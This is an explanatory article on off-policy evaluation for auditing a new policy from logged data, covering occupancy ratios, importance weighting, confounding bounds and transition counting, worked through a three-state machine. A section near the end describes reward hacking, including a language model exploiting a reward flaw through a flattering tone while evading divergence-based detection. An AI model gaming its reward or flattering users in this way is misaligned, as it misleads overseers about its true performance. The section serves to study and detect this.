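# Predicting where a new policy will spend its time from logged data

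## What is predicted, and why reweighting whole trajectories fails

Off-policy evaluation means predicting how one decision rule would behave from records that a different rule produced. It is needed when a trial would be costly or dangerous, as when a hospital considers a new dosing rule, a retailer a new recommender, or a car maker a new driving program. Li, Bi and Ding (2026) treat the task as an audit in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*. The auditor receives a fixed set of logs, knows the new rule in full, and has to estimate its performance before deployment.

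Most work in the field tries to predict the average reward a new policy would earn. That average depends on a fuller prediction, the share of time the policy would spend in each situation. A new policy changes the actions, and the actions change the situations, so the logged data contain both in the wrong proportions. Correcting for the actions is fairly easy, since we often know how likely each policy was to take each action, but correcting for the situations is much harder because nobody has yet observed which ones the new policy leads to.

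### States, policies and occupancy

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step t, the system is in a state S_t, a person or program takes an action A_t, a numerical reward follows, and the system moves at random to a next state. The Markov assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. The target policy π is the new one being evaluated, and the behaviour policy π_b is the one that produced the logs. The logs consist of runs, or trajectories, each made up of one-step records of state, action, reward and next state.

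Later steps usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives step t the weight γ^t, and 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon in steps, which is ten for γ = 0.9. The occupancy of a state-action pair is its discounted share of a policy's time:

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t P(S_t = s, A_t = a), with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1, and summing over the actions gives the occupancy d(s) of a state. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that d(s) is also the long-run share of time spent in s by a process that follows the policy but restarts with probability 1−γ at every step.

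A single prediction of d is enough to answer many audit questions, because each answer is an average Σ d(s,a) g(s,a), where g assigns a number to each state-action pair. If g is the reward, the sum is the expected reward per step, and dividing it by 1−γ gives the total discounted reward J(π), which is what off-policy evaluation usually estimates. If g is a cost, the sum is the expected cost. If g is 1 inside a hazardous region and 0 elsewhere, the sum is the share of time spent in that region.

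### A machine with three states

In a small example, a machine is normal, degraded or in hazard, and every run starts in normal. The operator has two actions, fast and cautious. With probability 0.5, the fast action moves the machine from normal to degraded, or from degraded to hazard. Otherwise it returns the machine to normal. The cautious action always leads to normal, and so does any action in hazard. The discount factor is 0.9. The behaviour policy takes the fast action 20% of the time in every state, and the target policy takes it 80% of the time.

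Because the transition probabilities are known here, the occupancies follow from the balance equation: a policy's occupancy of a state equals its share of starts there plus discounted arrivals. Write p for the probability of the fast action. The machine can enter degraded only from normal, and hazard only from degraded, each time through a fast action that goes wrong. So

d(degraded) = 0.9 × 0.5p × d(normal) and d(hazard) = 0.9 × 0.5p × d(degraded).

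The three shares add up to 1. The multiplier is 0.09 for the logs, so d(normal) = 1/(1 + 0.09 + 0.0081) = 0.911. It is 0.36 for the target policy, so d(normal) = 1/(1 + 0.36 + 0.1296) = 0.671.

The occupancy ratio is the target policy's occupancy of a state or state-action pair divided by the frequency of that state or pair in the logs. Here both use the same discounting. The ratio for a pair equals the ratio for its state times the action ratio π(a|s)/π_b(a|s). The action ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the fast action and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for the cautious one.

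| State | Occupancy in the logs | Occupancy under the target | Ratio for the state | Ratio with fast action | Ratio with cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.1% | 67.1% | 0.74 | 2.95 | 0.18 |
| Degraded | 8.2% | 24.2% | 2.95 | 11.8 | 0.74 |
| Hazard | 0.74% | 8.7% | 11.8 | 47.2 | 2.95 |

The target policy takes the fast action four times as often as the logging policy and spends 11.8 times as much of its time in hazard. Reaching hazard takes two fast actions in a row, which alone would give a factor of sixteen, but the target policy spends less of its time in normal, which lowers the factor.

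Suppose a fast action outside hazard gets a reward of 1 and each step in hazard gets a penalty of 10. Averaging under the occupancies gives +0.12 per step for the behaviour policy and −0.14 for the target. The target policy gets more reward from fast work (0.73 against 0.20), but its hazard penalties exceed that reward. The two averages show an auditor only that the new policy is worse. The occupancies also show why, and they let the auditor redo the calculation if someone disputes the penalty of 10.

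In practice the auditor doesn't know the transition probabilities, but the logs are enough if the occupancy ratio w(s,a) is available. Weighting each record by w turns an average over the logs into an average under the target policy, because the log frequency in the denominator of w cancels. This is called marginalized importance sampling (MIS). It requires coverage, meaning that the logs contain every state-action pair the target policy would visit.

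### The rival that uses no weights

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) instead learns a function Q(s,a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the target policy from then on. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes FQE as the prototype of many methods popular in practice. FQE starts from an arbitrary guess at Q. In each round, it labels every record with the observed reward plus γ times the current guess at the next state, averaged over the target policy's actions there. It then regresses the labels on the state-action pairs to get the next guess. After enough rounds, the auditor averages Q over the starting states, with the target policy choosing the first action.

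If the reward is 1 for each step in hazard and 0 elsewhere, the exact values under the target policy are 0.87 from normal, 1.11 from degraded and 1.78 from hazard. Every run starts in normal, so J is 0.87, and multiplying it by 1−γ gives the 8.7% in the table.

FQE needs new regressions for each cost function, whereas an occupancy ratio can be reused unchanged. The standard guarantees for FQE require realizability, meaning that the function class used in the regression contains the true Q. They also require completeness, a demanding condition under which the update of every function in the class stays in the class. Realizability alone is not sufficient. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 construction by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which FQE diverges even with infinite data and a class that contains the true Q.

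### Weighting whole trajectories

The classical correction works on complete runs. Multiply the action ratios along a logged run,

W = Π π(a_t|s_t)/π_b(a_t|s_t),

then multiply the run's total reward by W, and average over the runs. The probability of a run is a product of the starting probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities differ between the two policies, so everything else cancels in the ratio. The auditor therefore needs no model of the environment, and the estimate is unbiased as long as the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy would take. These are attractive properties, and for decisions that involve a single step the method works well enough that companies use it.

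Over many steps the weights become useless because almost all of the estimate comes from a few runs. In the three-state example, each fast action multiplies the weight by 4 and each cautious action divides it by 4. A typical logged run of ten steps contains two fast actions and has weight 4^−6, or about 0.0002. A typical run of the target policy contains eight fast actions and has weight 4,096, but only about one in 13,600 logged runs looks like this.

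The second moment of the weight, the average of its square, measures how widely the weights vary. For one step it is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × (1/4)² = 3.25. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) states that if the one-step ratios are independent and identically distributed under the logs, the second moment of a T-step weight is the one-step second moment to the power T. The rule holds exactly here because each policy uses the same probabilities in every state. The second moment is therefore about 363 for five steps, 131,000 for ten and 17 billion for twenty.

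Since the weights average 1, their variance is their second moment minus 1. With 10,000 logged runs of ten steps, the average weight has a standard error of about 3.6 around a true value of 1. Cutting that to 0.1 would take about 13 million runs. Runs with nine or ten fast actions would make up 38% of the target policy's runs, but a log of 10,000 runs has only about a 4% chance of containing any. In most such logs the weighted average therefore comes out too low, and so does its apparent spread, which means the log may not reveal the problem.

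Several refinements help, but none removes the exponential growth. The per-decision version weights the reward at step t only by the action ratios up to that step, because later actions cannot affect it. Discounting shrinks late terms, but with γ = 0.9 it multiplies the squared terms by 0.81 a step while the squared weights grow by a factor of 3.25, so their product still grows by a factor of 2.6 a step. Dividing by the sum of the weights, or combining the weights with an estimate of Q, reduces the variance in many cases. Jiang and Xie place these versions in the same class, with a sample requirement that scales as C^H, where C is the largest action ratio and H the number of steps.

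Trajectory weights are still a reasonable way to evaluate a target policy that is very close to the old one. If the target took the fast action 25% of the time instead of 80%, the second moment of the weights would be 1.016 after one step and only 4.7 after a hundred.

The amount of data that trajectory weighting needs grows exponentially with the length of the run, even when the log already contains enough information. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a system that has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy chooses between the actions with equal probability, and the target policy always takes the same one. After ten steps, on average only one logged run in 1,024 agrees with the target policy throughout, and all the others get weight zero. Yet the log contains many examples of both actions in the only state. Trajectory weighting doesn't use this information because it treats each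 run as a separate branch of a growing tree and ignores that different runs pass through the same states.

### Weighting visits to states

In *Consistent On-Line Off-Policy Evaluation*, Hallak and Mannor (2017) studied a method that updates value estimates one observation at a time. They reasoned that after many steps, they could replace the long product with the ratio of the two policies' long-run state distributions times the current step's action ratio. Liu, Li and colleagues built a general estimator on this idea and gave the failure of trajectory weights its usual name, the "curse of horizon". Hallak and Mannor's algorithm was the only earlier work they knew of that tried to estimate the state ratio. Their own estimator also handles continuous states, to which the earlier approach looked hard to extend.

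For the three-state machine, the second moment of the state-action occupancy ratio is about 7.3 and does not grow with run length, compared with 131,000 for the ten-step trajectory weight. For questions about states alone, the auditor can leave out the action ratio, which lowers the second moment to 2.2. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of occupancy ratios, because the 7.3 applies to single records, which are correlated within a run, and assumes that the auditor knows the ratio exactly. Trajectory weights require only the two policies' action probabilities, but the occupancy ratio also depends on the environment, so the auditor has to estimate it, which introduces further error.

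The action probabilities reveal little about that ratio, as two examples show. Liu, Li and colleagues place the states on a circle. The behaviour policy steps clockwise with a fixed probability, say 0.8, and the target policy steps counterclockwise with the same probability. The action ratios are again 4 and 1/4, and the trajectory weights explode as before. But by symmetry, both policies spend equal time in every state in the long run, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) uses the same ring to show that the curse of horizon affects even the simplest finite problems.

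Hallak and Mannor give an example in which two policies are nearly the same at each step but spend very different amounts of time in one state. On a line of 100 states, the behaviour policy moves left with probability 0.51 and the target policy moves right with probability 0.51. The behaviour policy spends about 0.08% of its time in the rightmost state, while the target policy spends about 4%, roughly fifty times as much.

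Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, proved how the two kinds of weight are related. At any step, the ratio of the two policies' chances of being at a state-action pair equals the average trajectory weight, up to that step, of all the logged runs that are at the pair. The same holds for states. In the three-state machine, 80% of logged runs are in normal after one step because of a cautious action, with weight 1/4, and another 10% because of a fast action that did no harm, with weight 4. Their average weight is (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 4)/0.9 = 0.67. The target policy's chance of being in normal at that step is 60% and the logging policy's chance is 90%, so the ratio is also 0.67. Occupancy weighting averages over the different ways the machine could have reached its current state, which under the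 Markov assumption do not affect what happens next.

Averaging reduces the variance of each step's term, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill found that it can increase the variance of the total. In one of their two-step examples, the variance is 0.23 with whole-trajectory weights, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with the exact state-action ratio at each step. This can happen because the terms for different steps are correlated, and averaging can remove correlations that make their errors cancel. Occupancy weights have the advantage over long horizons. Under mild conditions, the variance of whole-trajectory weighting always grows exponentially with the number of steps, while they give conditions under which the variance with occupancy weights grows no faster than the square of that number.

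### What occupancies leave out

Trajectory weights, where usable, can be used to estimate any property of a run, whereas occupancies give only averages over single steps. Chen and colleagues describe switching to occupancies as keeping long-run averages and giving up the trajectory. This can matter a good deal for an audit, because the target policy's 8.7% occupancy in hazard does not determine the chance that a run enters hazard within ten steps, or whether the visits are spread evenly over runs or concentrated in a few. An auditor who needs such a figure has to add the relevant history to the state, for instance as a marker for "has already been in hazard".

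The larger risk is that the recorded state omits something that affects what happens next. Treating the whole history of observations and actions as the state restores the Markov assumption, but then once two runs differ, they never share a state again. Jiang and Xie note that the ratio for a history is the same product of action ratios used to reweight whole trajectories.

*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves that, in general, no estimator can avoid needing a number of runs that grows exponentially with the horizon. In its construction, an agent moves along two lanes that look identical in the logs, and the only unknown is which lane the first step leads to. Gates reset the lane. The behaviour policy, whose choices depend on its own past actions, usually passes a gate eventually, but the target policy never does. A logged run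 that has passed a gate carries no information about the first step. To succeed nine times in ten, the best possible estimator needs 43 runs when the horizon is four steps and 143,982 when it is 24. This holds even though the behaviour policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/6 and is in each lane at least a third of the time. If the log records the lane from the second step on, four runs are enough at any horizon.

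## Setting the audit question and preparing the logs

Before fitting any model, an auditor has to choose the quantity to measure, the time period, the starting states, and the variables that define the state. More data will not correct a mistake in these choices, because even a perfect estimator would converge to the wrong quantity.

### From a worry to a number

To measure a concern about a new policy, the auditor writes it as a function g. This usually means choosing a set of states or state-action pairs and estimating what share of its time the policy would spend there. The auditor should fix the set before seeing any estimates, because a small change to its boundary can change the answer a lot.

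Many other questions reduce to this form. The rate at which the new policy overrides an active alarm is one occupancy divided by another. If the state includes group membership, the auditor can also compute the share of a group's time spent in the hazardous set. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, suggest separate evaluations for protected groups, because benefits to some people can offset harm to others in an overall average.

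To check whether a run ever enters the hazard, the auditor adds a marker that switches on at the first entry and stays on. If the first entry comes at step τ, the marker contributes γ^τ to the discounted occupancy. The average of γ^τ over runs is the probability that a run has reached the hazard by a step drawn at random with the discount weights. For the three-state machine under the target policy, this probability is 49%, although the machine spends only 8.7% of its time in hazard.

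Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) note in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* that the same ratio works for any reward function, so an auditor can add a new penalty after fitting the ratio. A different target policy, discount factor, starting distribution or state description requires a new ratio. Accuracy also varies with the question, since an answer about a rare hazard may depend on a handful of records.

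### Choosing the horizon

Instead of discounting, an auditor can use a fixed-horizon occupancy, which weights the first H steps equally and ignores the rest, or a long-run average, which is the limit as H grows. The choice matters most for hazards that arise late. Suppose a policy behaves safely for its first 50 steps and then enters a hazard and stays there:

| Kind of occupancy | Share of time in hazard |
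|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 0.5% |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 61% |
| First 100 steps | 50% |
| Long-run average | 100% |

A hazard that cannot begin before step k has a discounted occupancy of at most γ^k. For the steps from k onward to have half the total weight, the effective horizon must be nearly one and a half times k. The discount factor used to train the policy may be far too low for this, so the auditor should choose one based on the time scale of the harm.

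A higher γ gives more weight to later steps, which the logs may not cover. If every logged run stops after 50 steps, a discounted occupancy with γ = 0.99 gives 61% of its weight to steps that no run contains. The estimate for those steps relies on the transition probabilities staying the same over time. If a machine wears out, the state should include its age, and the logs then have no data on machines older than those in the runs.

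Long-run averages avoid the choice of γ, but they require the process to keep returning to the same states, which Kallus and Zhou assume. These averages measure irreversible harm poorly. If a system can never leave the hazard and every policy always has some chance of entering it, the long-run share of time spent there is 100% for every policy, even if some policies get there much sooner than others.

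A fixed horizon suits tasks with a natural end, such as a course of treatment or a delivery. The ratio then changes from step to step, so the auditor has to fit a separate ratio for each step or include the step number in the state. Either choice leaves fewer records for each fit.

### Starting states and the state description

The starting distribution should describe the deployment, which may differ from the logs. A factory may have logged new machines but plan to use the policy on worn ones. In the three-state example, starting in degraded instead of normal raises the target policy's hazard occupancy from 8.7% to 11.1%. The start does not affect long-run averages when the process keeps returning to the same states.

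The state must include every variable that the target policy or g uses, and anything else that affects the next state. It can include only what was known before the action, because a later measurement may be a result of the action. Adding variables makes the Markov assumption more plausible but makes it harder to find logged records that match the states the target policy would reach.

Omitting a disturbance from the logs is harmless if it arises independently at each step and the behaviour policy did not react to it, because its effect is then part of the transition probabilities. The omission causes problems when the disturbance also influenced the logged actions.

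Suppose a machine is noisy at half of all steps, chosen at random. A fast action goes wrong 90% of the time when the machine is noisy and 10% of the time when it is quiet. The operator hears the noise and runs fast at 5% of noisy steps and 35% of quiet ones, but the log does not record the noise. Only 20% of the logged fast actions went wrong, because the operator mostly chose them at quiet moments. Under a new policy that does not depend on the noise, half of the fast actions would go wrong. In the three-state machine, this difference would lead to an estimated hazard occupancy of 1.8% when the true value is 8.7%. More logs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

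### Unobserved confounding and the bounds it allows

The noise is an unobserved confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the logged actions and what follows them. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) argue in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that such variables are almost always present when the behaviour policy is unknown. For example, clinicians react to how a patient looks, and even automated systems in technology firms use features that nobody logs.

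Without some limit on the confounding, the logs do not determine the new policy's performance. Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that for any two values of the hidden variable, the odds of choosing one action over another differ by at most a factor of Γ. A Γ of 1 means no confounding, and the noisy machine has a Γ of about 10. Because Γ cannot be estimated from the logs, people who know how the decisions were made have to judge which values are plausible.

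Small amounts of confounding at every step can add up to a large bias. In an example from the same paper, a hidden coin flip decides the outcome and the actions have no effect. With Γ = 2, the behaviour policy takes action 1 with probability 0.59 after heads and 0.41 after tails. Among ten-step runs that take action 1 throughout, heads outnumber tails by 32 to 1. Trajectory weighting therefore estimates a 97% success rate for the policy "always take action 1", when the true rate is 50%. Occupancy weights are more accurate in this example. If the outcome appears as a reward at every step, they give an estimate of 59% for runs of any length, because each weight involves a single action. A larger log does not remove the remaining error.

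Namkoong and colleagues obtain useful bounds by assuming that confounding affects only one decision, at a known step. They tested the method on a sepsis simulator, comparing a policy that gives antibiotics at the first step with one that does not. Their bounds could distinguish the two policies until Γ reached 5.6, while a simpler bound, which multiplies or divides each run's weight by Γ, could do so only until 1.75. The method still uses products of action ratios, and they found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps.

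Kallus and Zhou instead use occupancy ratios to bound the long-run average. For each candidate ratio, they check whether some behaviour policy within the limit set by Γ would satisfy the balance equation and match the logged transitions. The bounds are the lowest and highest averages among the ratios that pass. They are sharp, meaning that every value between them is compatible with the data and the assumptions. Their Γ compares the true action odds with the average odds in the same recorded state, so the same value of Γ allows more confounding than in Namkoong and colleagues' model.

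The approach requires the occupancy ratio to be the same for every value of the hidden variable. This holds if the variable is fixed for each individual or drawn anew at each step, but it can fail if past actions influence the variable, as when fast running causes hidden wear. The evidence comes from two small tests, a random walk and a grid of nine squares. In the random walk, the hidden variable moved the probability of one action between 1/4 and 3/4, and the bounds contained the true value at Γ = 3, which corresponds exactly to that amount of confounding. The work needed for an exact calculation grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, so Kallus and Zhou use an approximate search for larger problems. They recommend using the bounds to decide whether to collect more data or run a trial, not as a substitute for either.

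### When the logs lack action probabilities

Every method needs the target policy's action probabilities, which the auditor has. Trajectory weighting and estimators that multiply a learned state ratio by the action ratio also need the behaviour policy's probabilities. FQE and methods that learn the state-action ratio directly, such as DualDICE, do not. From the logs, the method of van der Laan and Kallus needs only state-action pairs and the states that followed them. It can use logs pooled from several policies, with each pair's frequency in the pool as the denominator of the ratio. None of these methods removes confounding, because confounding makes the logged transitions themselves misleading.

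If a method needs the missing probabilities, the auditor can estimate them by predicting the logged action from the state. This can give better results than using the true probabilities, because the estimates correct for chance variation in the sample. Suppose the behaviour policy took an action half the time, but by chance the action appears in 60 of 100 records. For a target policy that always takes this action, weights from the true probability average 1.2, while weights from the estimated probability average 1, as they should.

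*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains why including past states and actions in the prediction can help even when the behaviour policy ignored them. The paper proves that including them lowers the variance in large samples, and that longer histories lower it further, but that it increases the bias in small samples. The results also cover MIS. Because of the small-sample bias, an auditor with few runs should keep the prediction model simple, and use the true probabilities as a comparison if the system recorded them.

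### Records that are missing for a reason

Logs often end early or have gaps. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies runs that stop before their planned end. The loss is ignorable if, given the recorded history, the chance of dropping out does not depend on the next reward and state. Wang, Xu and colleagues show that the usual value estimates then remain valid. If the chance does depend on them, the loss is nonignorable and the estimates can be biased. For example, people are more likely to rate films they enjoyed, so two genres may both appear to please everyone.

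Missing records can also hide a hazard. Suppose half of a machine's fast actions lead to hazard, but a sensor failure erases the record in half of those cases. Hazard then follows only a third of the recorded fast actions. Wang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each surviving record by one over its probability of surviving. In this example, each recorded entry into hazard would count twice.

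That probability is hard to learn because it depends on missing values. Wang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the data do not determine it without an additional variable, such as one that is related to the missing outcome but does not separately affect whether that outcome is recorded. The auditor also cannot tell from the logs alone whether a loss is ignorable, and so has to find out how records come to be lost.

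Some early endings are outcomes and should not count as missing data. Wang and colleagues treat death in intensive care as a cause of missing severity scores, and ask what the average would have been with complete runs. They object to giving such endings a large negative reward, because the size of the penalty is arbitrary and affects the result. An occupancy auditor can avoid the penalty by making death a permanent state and reporting its occupancy.

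### When nobody can name the hazard

An auditor may also worry about reward hacking, in which a policy trained on a proxy reward, an imperfect measure of what its designers want, increases the proxy while the true reward falls. The auditor cannot write down g for an unknown hack, but can measure how far the new policy's occupancy is from that of a trusted policy.

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the reason for using occupancies. For any reward between 0 and 1, the two policies' average rewards per step differ by no more than the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancies. The corresponding bound from differences in actions is weaker by a factor of 1/(1−γ). On a cliff road, for instance, a small increase in the probability of a sharp turn greatly changes where a car ends up.

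Earlier detectors, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), ran the unknown policy in a simulator, five times for traffic and 32 times for COVID. They then measured how its action probabilities differed from a trusted policy's in the states the unknown policy visited.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of divergence in four simulated tasks. They trained policies on flawed proxies, with penalties of various strengths for departing from a safe policy, and divided each training run into ten segments. A segment counted as reward hacking if the policy earned more proxy reward but less true reward than the safe policy. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen hacking segment has a larger divergence than a randomly chosen segment without hacking, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

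| Task | Occupancy divergence | Action divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Merging traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Insulin dosing | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Laidlaw and colleagues obtained these results by running both policies in the simulators and training a classifier to tell their state-action pairs apart. The classifier's output approximates the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. Because the rollouts were fresh, the scores do not show how well the warning would work with a ratio estimated from old logs. They are also weak evidence about false alarms where hacking is rare, because the experimenters chose settings in which hacking would occur if no penalty was applied.

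An auditor who holds logs from the trusted policy could compute the same divergence as the average of w log w, where w is the fitted occupancy ratio. In a bachelor's thesis, *The Effect of State-visitation Mismatch on Off-policy Performance*, Chen (2024) estimated a similar divergence from logs of a small grid game. Chen studied how the divergence relates to estimation error but reached no firm conclusion, and did not study reward hacking.

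A large divergence is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show a problem, since a better policy will also visit different states. A small divergence does not guarantee safety either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a language model can exploit a flaw, for example by adopting a flattering tone, with little effect on its overall divergence from the original model. Comparing occupancies instead of action distributions does not help in this case, because each sequence of words leads to its own state, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two divergences are then equal.

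Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate how much a proxy can guarantee. Suppose it has correlation r with the true reward under the trusted policy, and the new policy raises it by m standard deviations. The true reward then changes by at least

r·m − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − m²)

standard deviations, where χ² is the second moment of the occupancy ratio minus 1. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and the three-state machine's χ² of 6.3, the bound is −0.10, so even this proxy does not guarantee an improvement. The bound also requires the trusted policy to visit every state-action pair that the new one visits. Elsewhere the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be.

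## Counting transitions and simulating forward

When a system has few states, an auditor can use the logs to count how often each action in each state leads to each next state. The auditor can estimate transition probabilities from these counts and combine them with the target policy's action probabilities to calculate where that policy would take the system, without using trajectory weights.

### The recursion

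Let n(s,a) be the number of logged records with action a in state s, and n(s,a,s′) the number of those that led to s′. The estimated transition probability is P̂(s′|s,a) = n(s,a,s′)/n(s,a). If d_t(s) is the target policy's share in state s at step t, its shares one step later are

d_{t+1}(s′) = Σ d_t(s) π(a|s) P̂(s′|s,a), with the sum running over all s and a.

The auditor starts with the distribution of starting states, uses the counted transitions and the new policy's action probabilities to calculate the share of runs in each state at the next step, and repeats this for each later step. Summing each state's shares over time, with discounted or equal weights, gives its occupancy under the new policy. Dividing that by the state's logged frequency, weighted in the same way, gives the occupancy ratio.

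Suppose the operator of the three-state machine has logged 1,000 runs, with these invented counts for the first two steps:

| Step | State | Records | Fast actions | Fast actions that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | 1,000 | 200 | 104 |
| 1 | Normal | 896 | 180 | 88 |
| 1 | Degraded | 104 | 26 | 12 |

The target policy takes the fast action 80% of the time. At step 1, it is in degraded 0.8 × 104/200 = 41.6% of the time and in normal the other 58.4%. At step 2, it is in hazard 0.416 × 0.8 × 12/26 = 15.4% of the time and in degraded 0.584 × 0.8 × 88/180 = 22.8%, which leaves 61.8% in normal. The exact values are 16%, 24% and 60%. Only 12 logged runs, or 1.2%, are in hazard at step 2, so the estimated ratio there is 12.8. Over steps 0 to 2 with equal weights, hazard takes up 5.1% of the target policy's time and 0.4% of the logs.

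If the transition probabilities stay the same over time, the auditor can pool the counts from different steps and solve the balance equation directly. Here 192 of 380 fast actions in normal went wrong. Treating it as known that hazard leads back to normal, the auditor estimates a discounted hazard occupancy of 8.1% for γ = 0.9. The exact value is 8.7%.

The log contains 1,000 runs, but the hazard estimate depends mostly on the 26 fast actions taken in the degraded state. The estimate's standard error at step 2 is about 3.4 percentage points.

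### How the error grows with the horizon

Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, studied systems with few states but too many actions to count each one separately. Their estimator counts moves between states and weights each move by its action ratio:

P̂_π(s′|s) = (1/n(s)) Σ π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), with the sum running over the logged moves from s to s′.

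The recursion then proceeds as before. The estimate of total reward is each state's share times its average reward, weighted by the same action ratios, summed over states and steps. This is the same as weighting the logged records by the estimated state ratio.

For the move from degraded to hazard, the weighted estimate is 12 × 4/104 = 0.46, while counting by action gives 0.8 × 12/26 = 0.37. The true value is 0.4. The weighted estimate is high because the operator happened to run fast in 25% of these records instead of the usual 20%.

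Xie and colleagues proved that with n runs of H steps, the main part of the mean squared error is at most

(1/n) Σ_t Σ_s [d_t(s)²/b_t(s)] × Var[ρ_t (r_t + V(s_{t+1})) | s].

Here b_t(s) is the behaviour policy's share in state s at step t. The first factor equals d_t(s) times the state ratio, so it is large for states that the target policy visits often and the logs rarely contain. The second factor is the variance, under the behaviour policy, of ρ_t(r_t + V(s_{t+1})), where ρ_t is the action ratio, r_t is the reward and V(s_{t+1}) is the expected later reward. Each term contains a single action ratio instead of a long product of ratios.

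The full bound multiplies this sum by a factor that approaches 1 as n grows, and adds a term that shrinks as 1/n². The bound applies only when n is large enough for the log to contain every relevant state many times. Each step's estimate inherits the errors of all earlier steps, so errors could grow rapidly from step to step. As part of the proof, Xie and colleagues rule this out by showing that the variance of an estimated state share grows at most linearly with the step number.

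If each reward is at most R and has noise variance σ², the bound simplifies to

(4/n) τ_a τ_s (Hσ² + H³R²),

where τ_a and τ_s are the largest action ratio and the largest state ratio at any step. The squared error can thus grow as H³. Total reward itself usually grows in proportion to H, so a run ten times longer needs about ten times as many runs for the same percentage accuracy. The growth is slower in some cases, for instance only linear in H when the total reward stays bounded, as in a game with a single prize at the end.

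Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, reduced H³ to H² by counting each action separately, as in the worked example. Their leading term is

(1/n) Σ_t Σ_{s,a} [d_t(s,a)²/b_t(s,a)] × Var[r_t + V(s_{t+1}) | s,a].

The variance is now calculated for a given action, so it no longer includes chance variation in how often the operator chose each action. The result equals the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on how accurate any estimator can be in large samples. The method also doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities, but it does need a finite set of actions and enough records of each in every state. The paper left open whether H³ is unavoidable with infinitely many actions.

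For the three-state machine, the leading terms give these standard errors with 1,000 logged runs:

| Method | Share in hazard at step 2 (exact: 16%) | Share in hazard at step 10 (exact: 10.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory weights up to that step | 5.0 points | about 430 points |
| Xie and colleagues | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Yin and Wang | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |

At step 2, Xie and colleagues' estimator is no better than trajectory weighting, because the only way to reach hazard by then is to take two fast actions in a row. By step 10, many different histories lead to hazard, and merging them removes almost all of the variance.

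A missing count can go unnoticed. Yin and Wang's algorithm sets the transition probabilities to zero for any state-action pair missing from the log. If nobody had run the degraded machine fast, the estimated hazard share at step 2 would be zero. A third of the target policy's probability would also be missing, so the auditor should check that the shares at every step add up to 1.

In one test by Xie and colleagues, with 64 steps and a continuous range of actions, their estimator's error fell steadily as the number of runs grew. The error of Liu, Li and colleagues' method, which uses a long-run state ratio, stopped falling because the system's long-run behaviour poorly approximated its behaviour within 64 steps.

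### Grouping continuous states

Counting transitions requires states that recur, but continuous measurements almost never repeat exactly. The usual remedy is to divide the measurements into cells. Xie and colleagues did this for Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Its state has only two variables, position and speed. With ten cells per variable, two variables need 100 cells and six need a million, so a larger system needs a coarser grouping that keeps only a few features.

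Pavse and Hanna (2022) proved in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* that grouping states never increases the variance of the exact occupancy ratio. The ratio for a group is the average of its members' ratios, weighted by how often they occur in the logs. In their example, two interchangeable states have ratios of about 0 and 100, and the merged state has a ratio of 1.

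If the auditor knew the exact group ratios, the estimate would be unbiased as long as all states in a group had the same reward, or more generally the same value of g. Estimating the ratios from grouped data also requires that all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each group under a given action, and that the target policy choose each action with the same probability in all of them.

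Merging normal and degraded into a single "running" state distorts the estimate because their transitions differ. Both states look equally harmless, but degraded is one step closer to the hazard. In the discounted logs, the running machine is degraded 8% of the time, so a fast action appears to lead to hazard 4% of the time. Under the target policy, the machine would be degraded 26% of the time when running, and a fast action would lead to hazard 13% of the time. The grouped calculation therefore gives a hazard occupancy of 2.9% when the true value is 8.7%, and more logs would not correct it.

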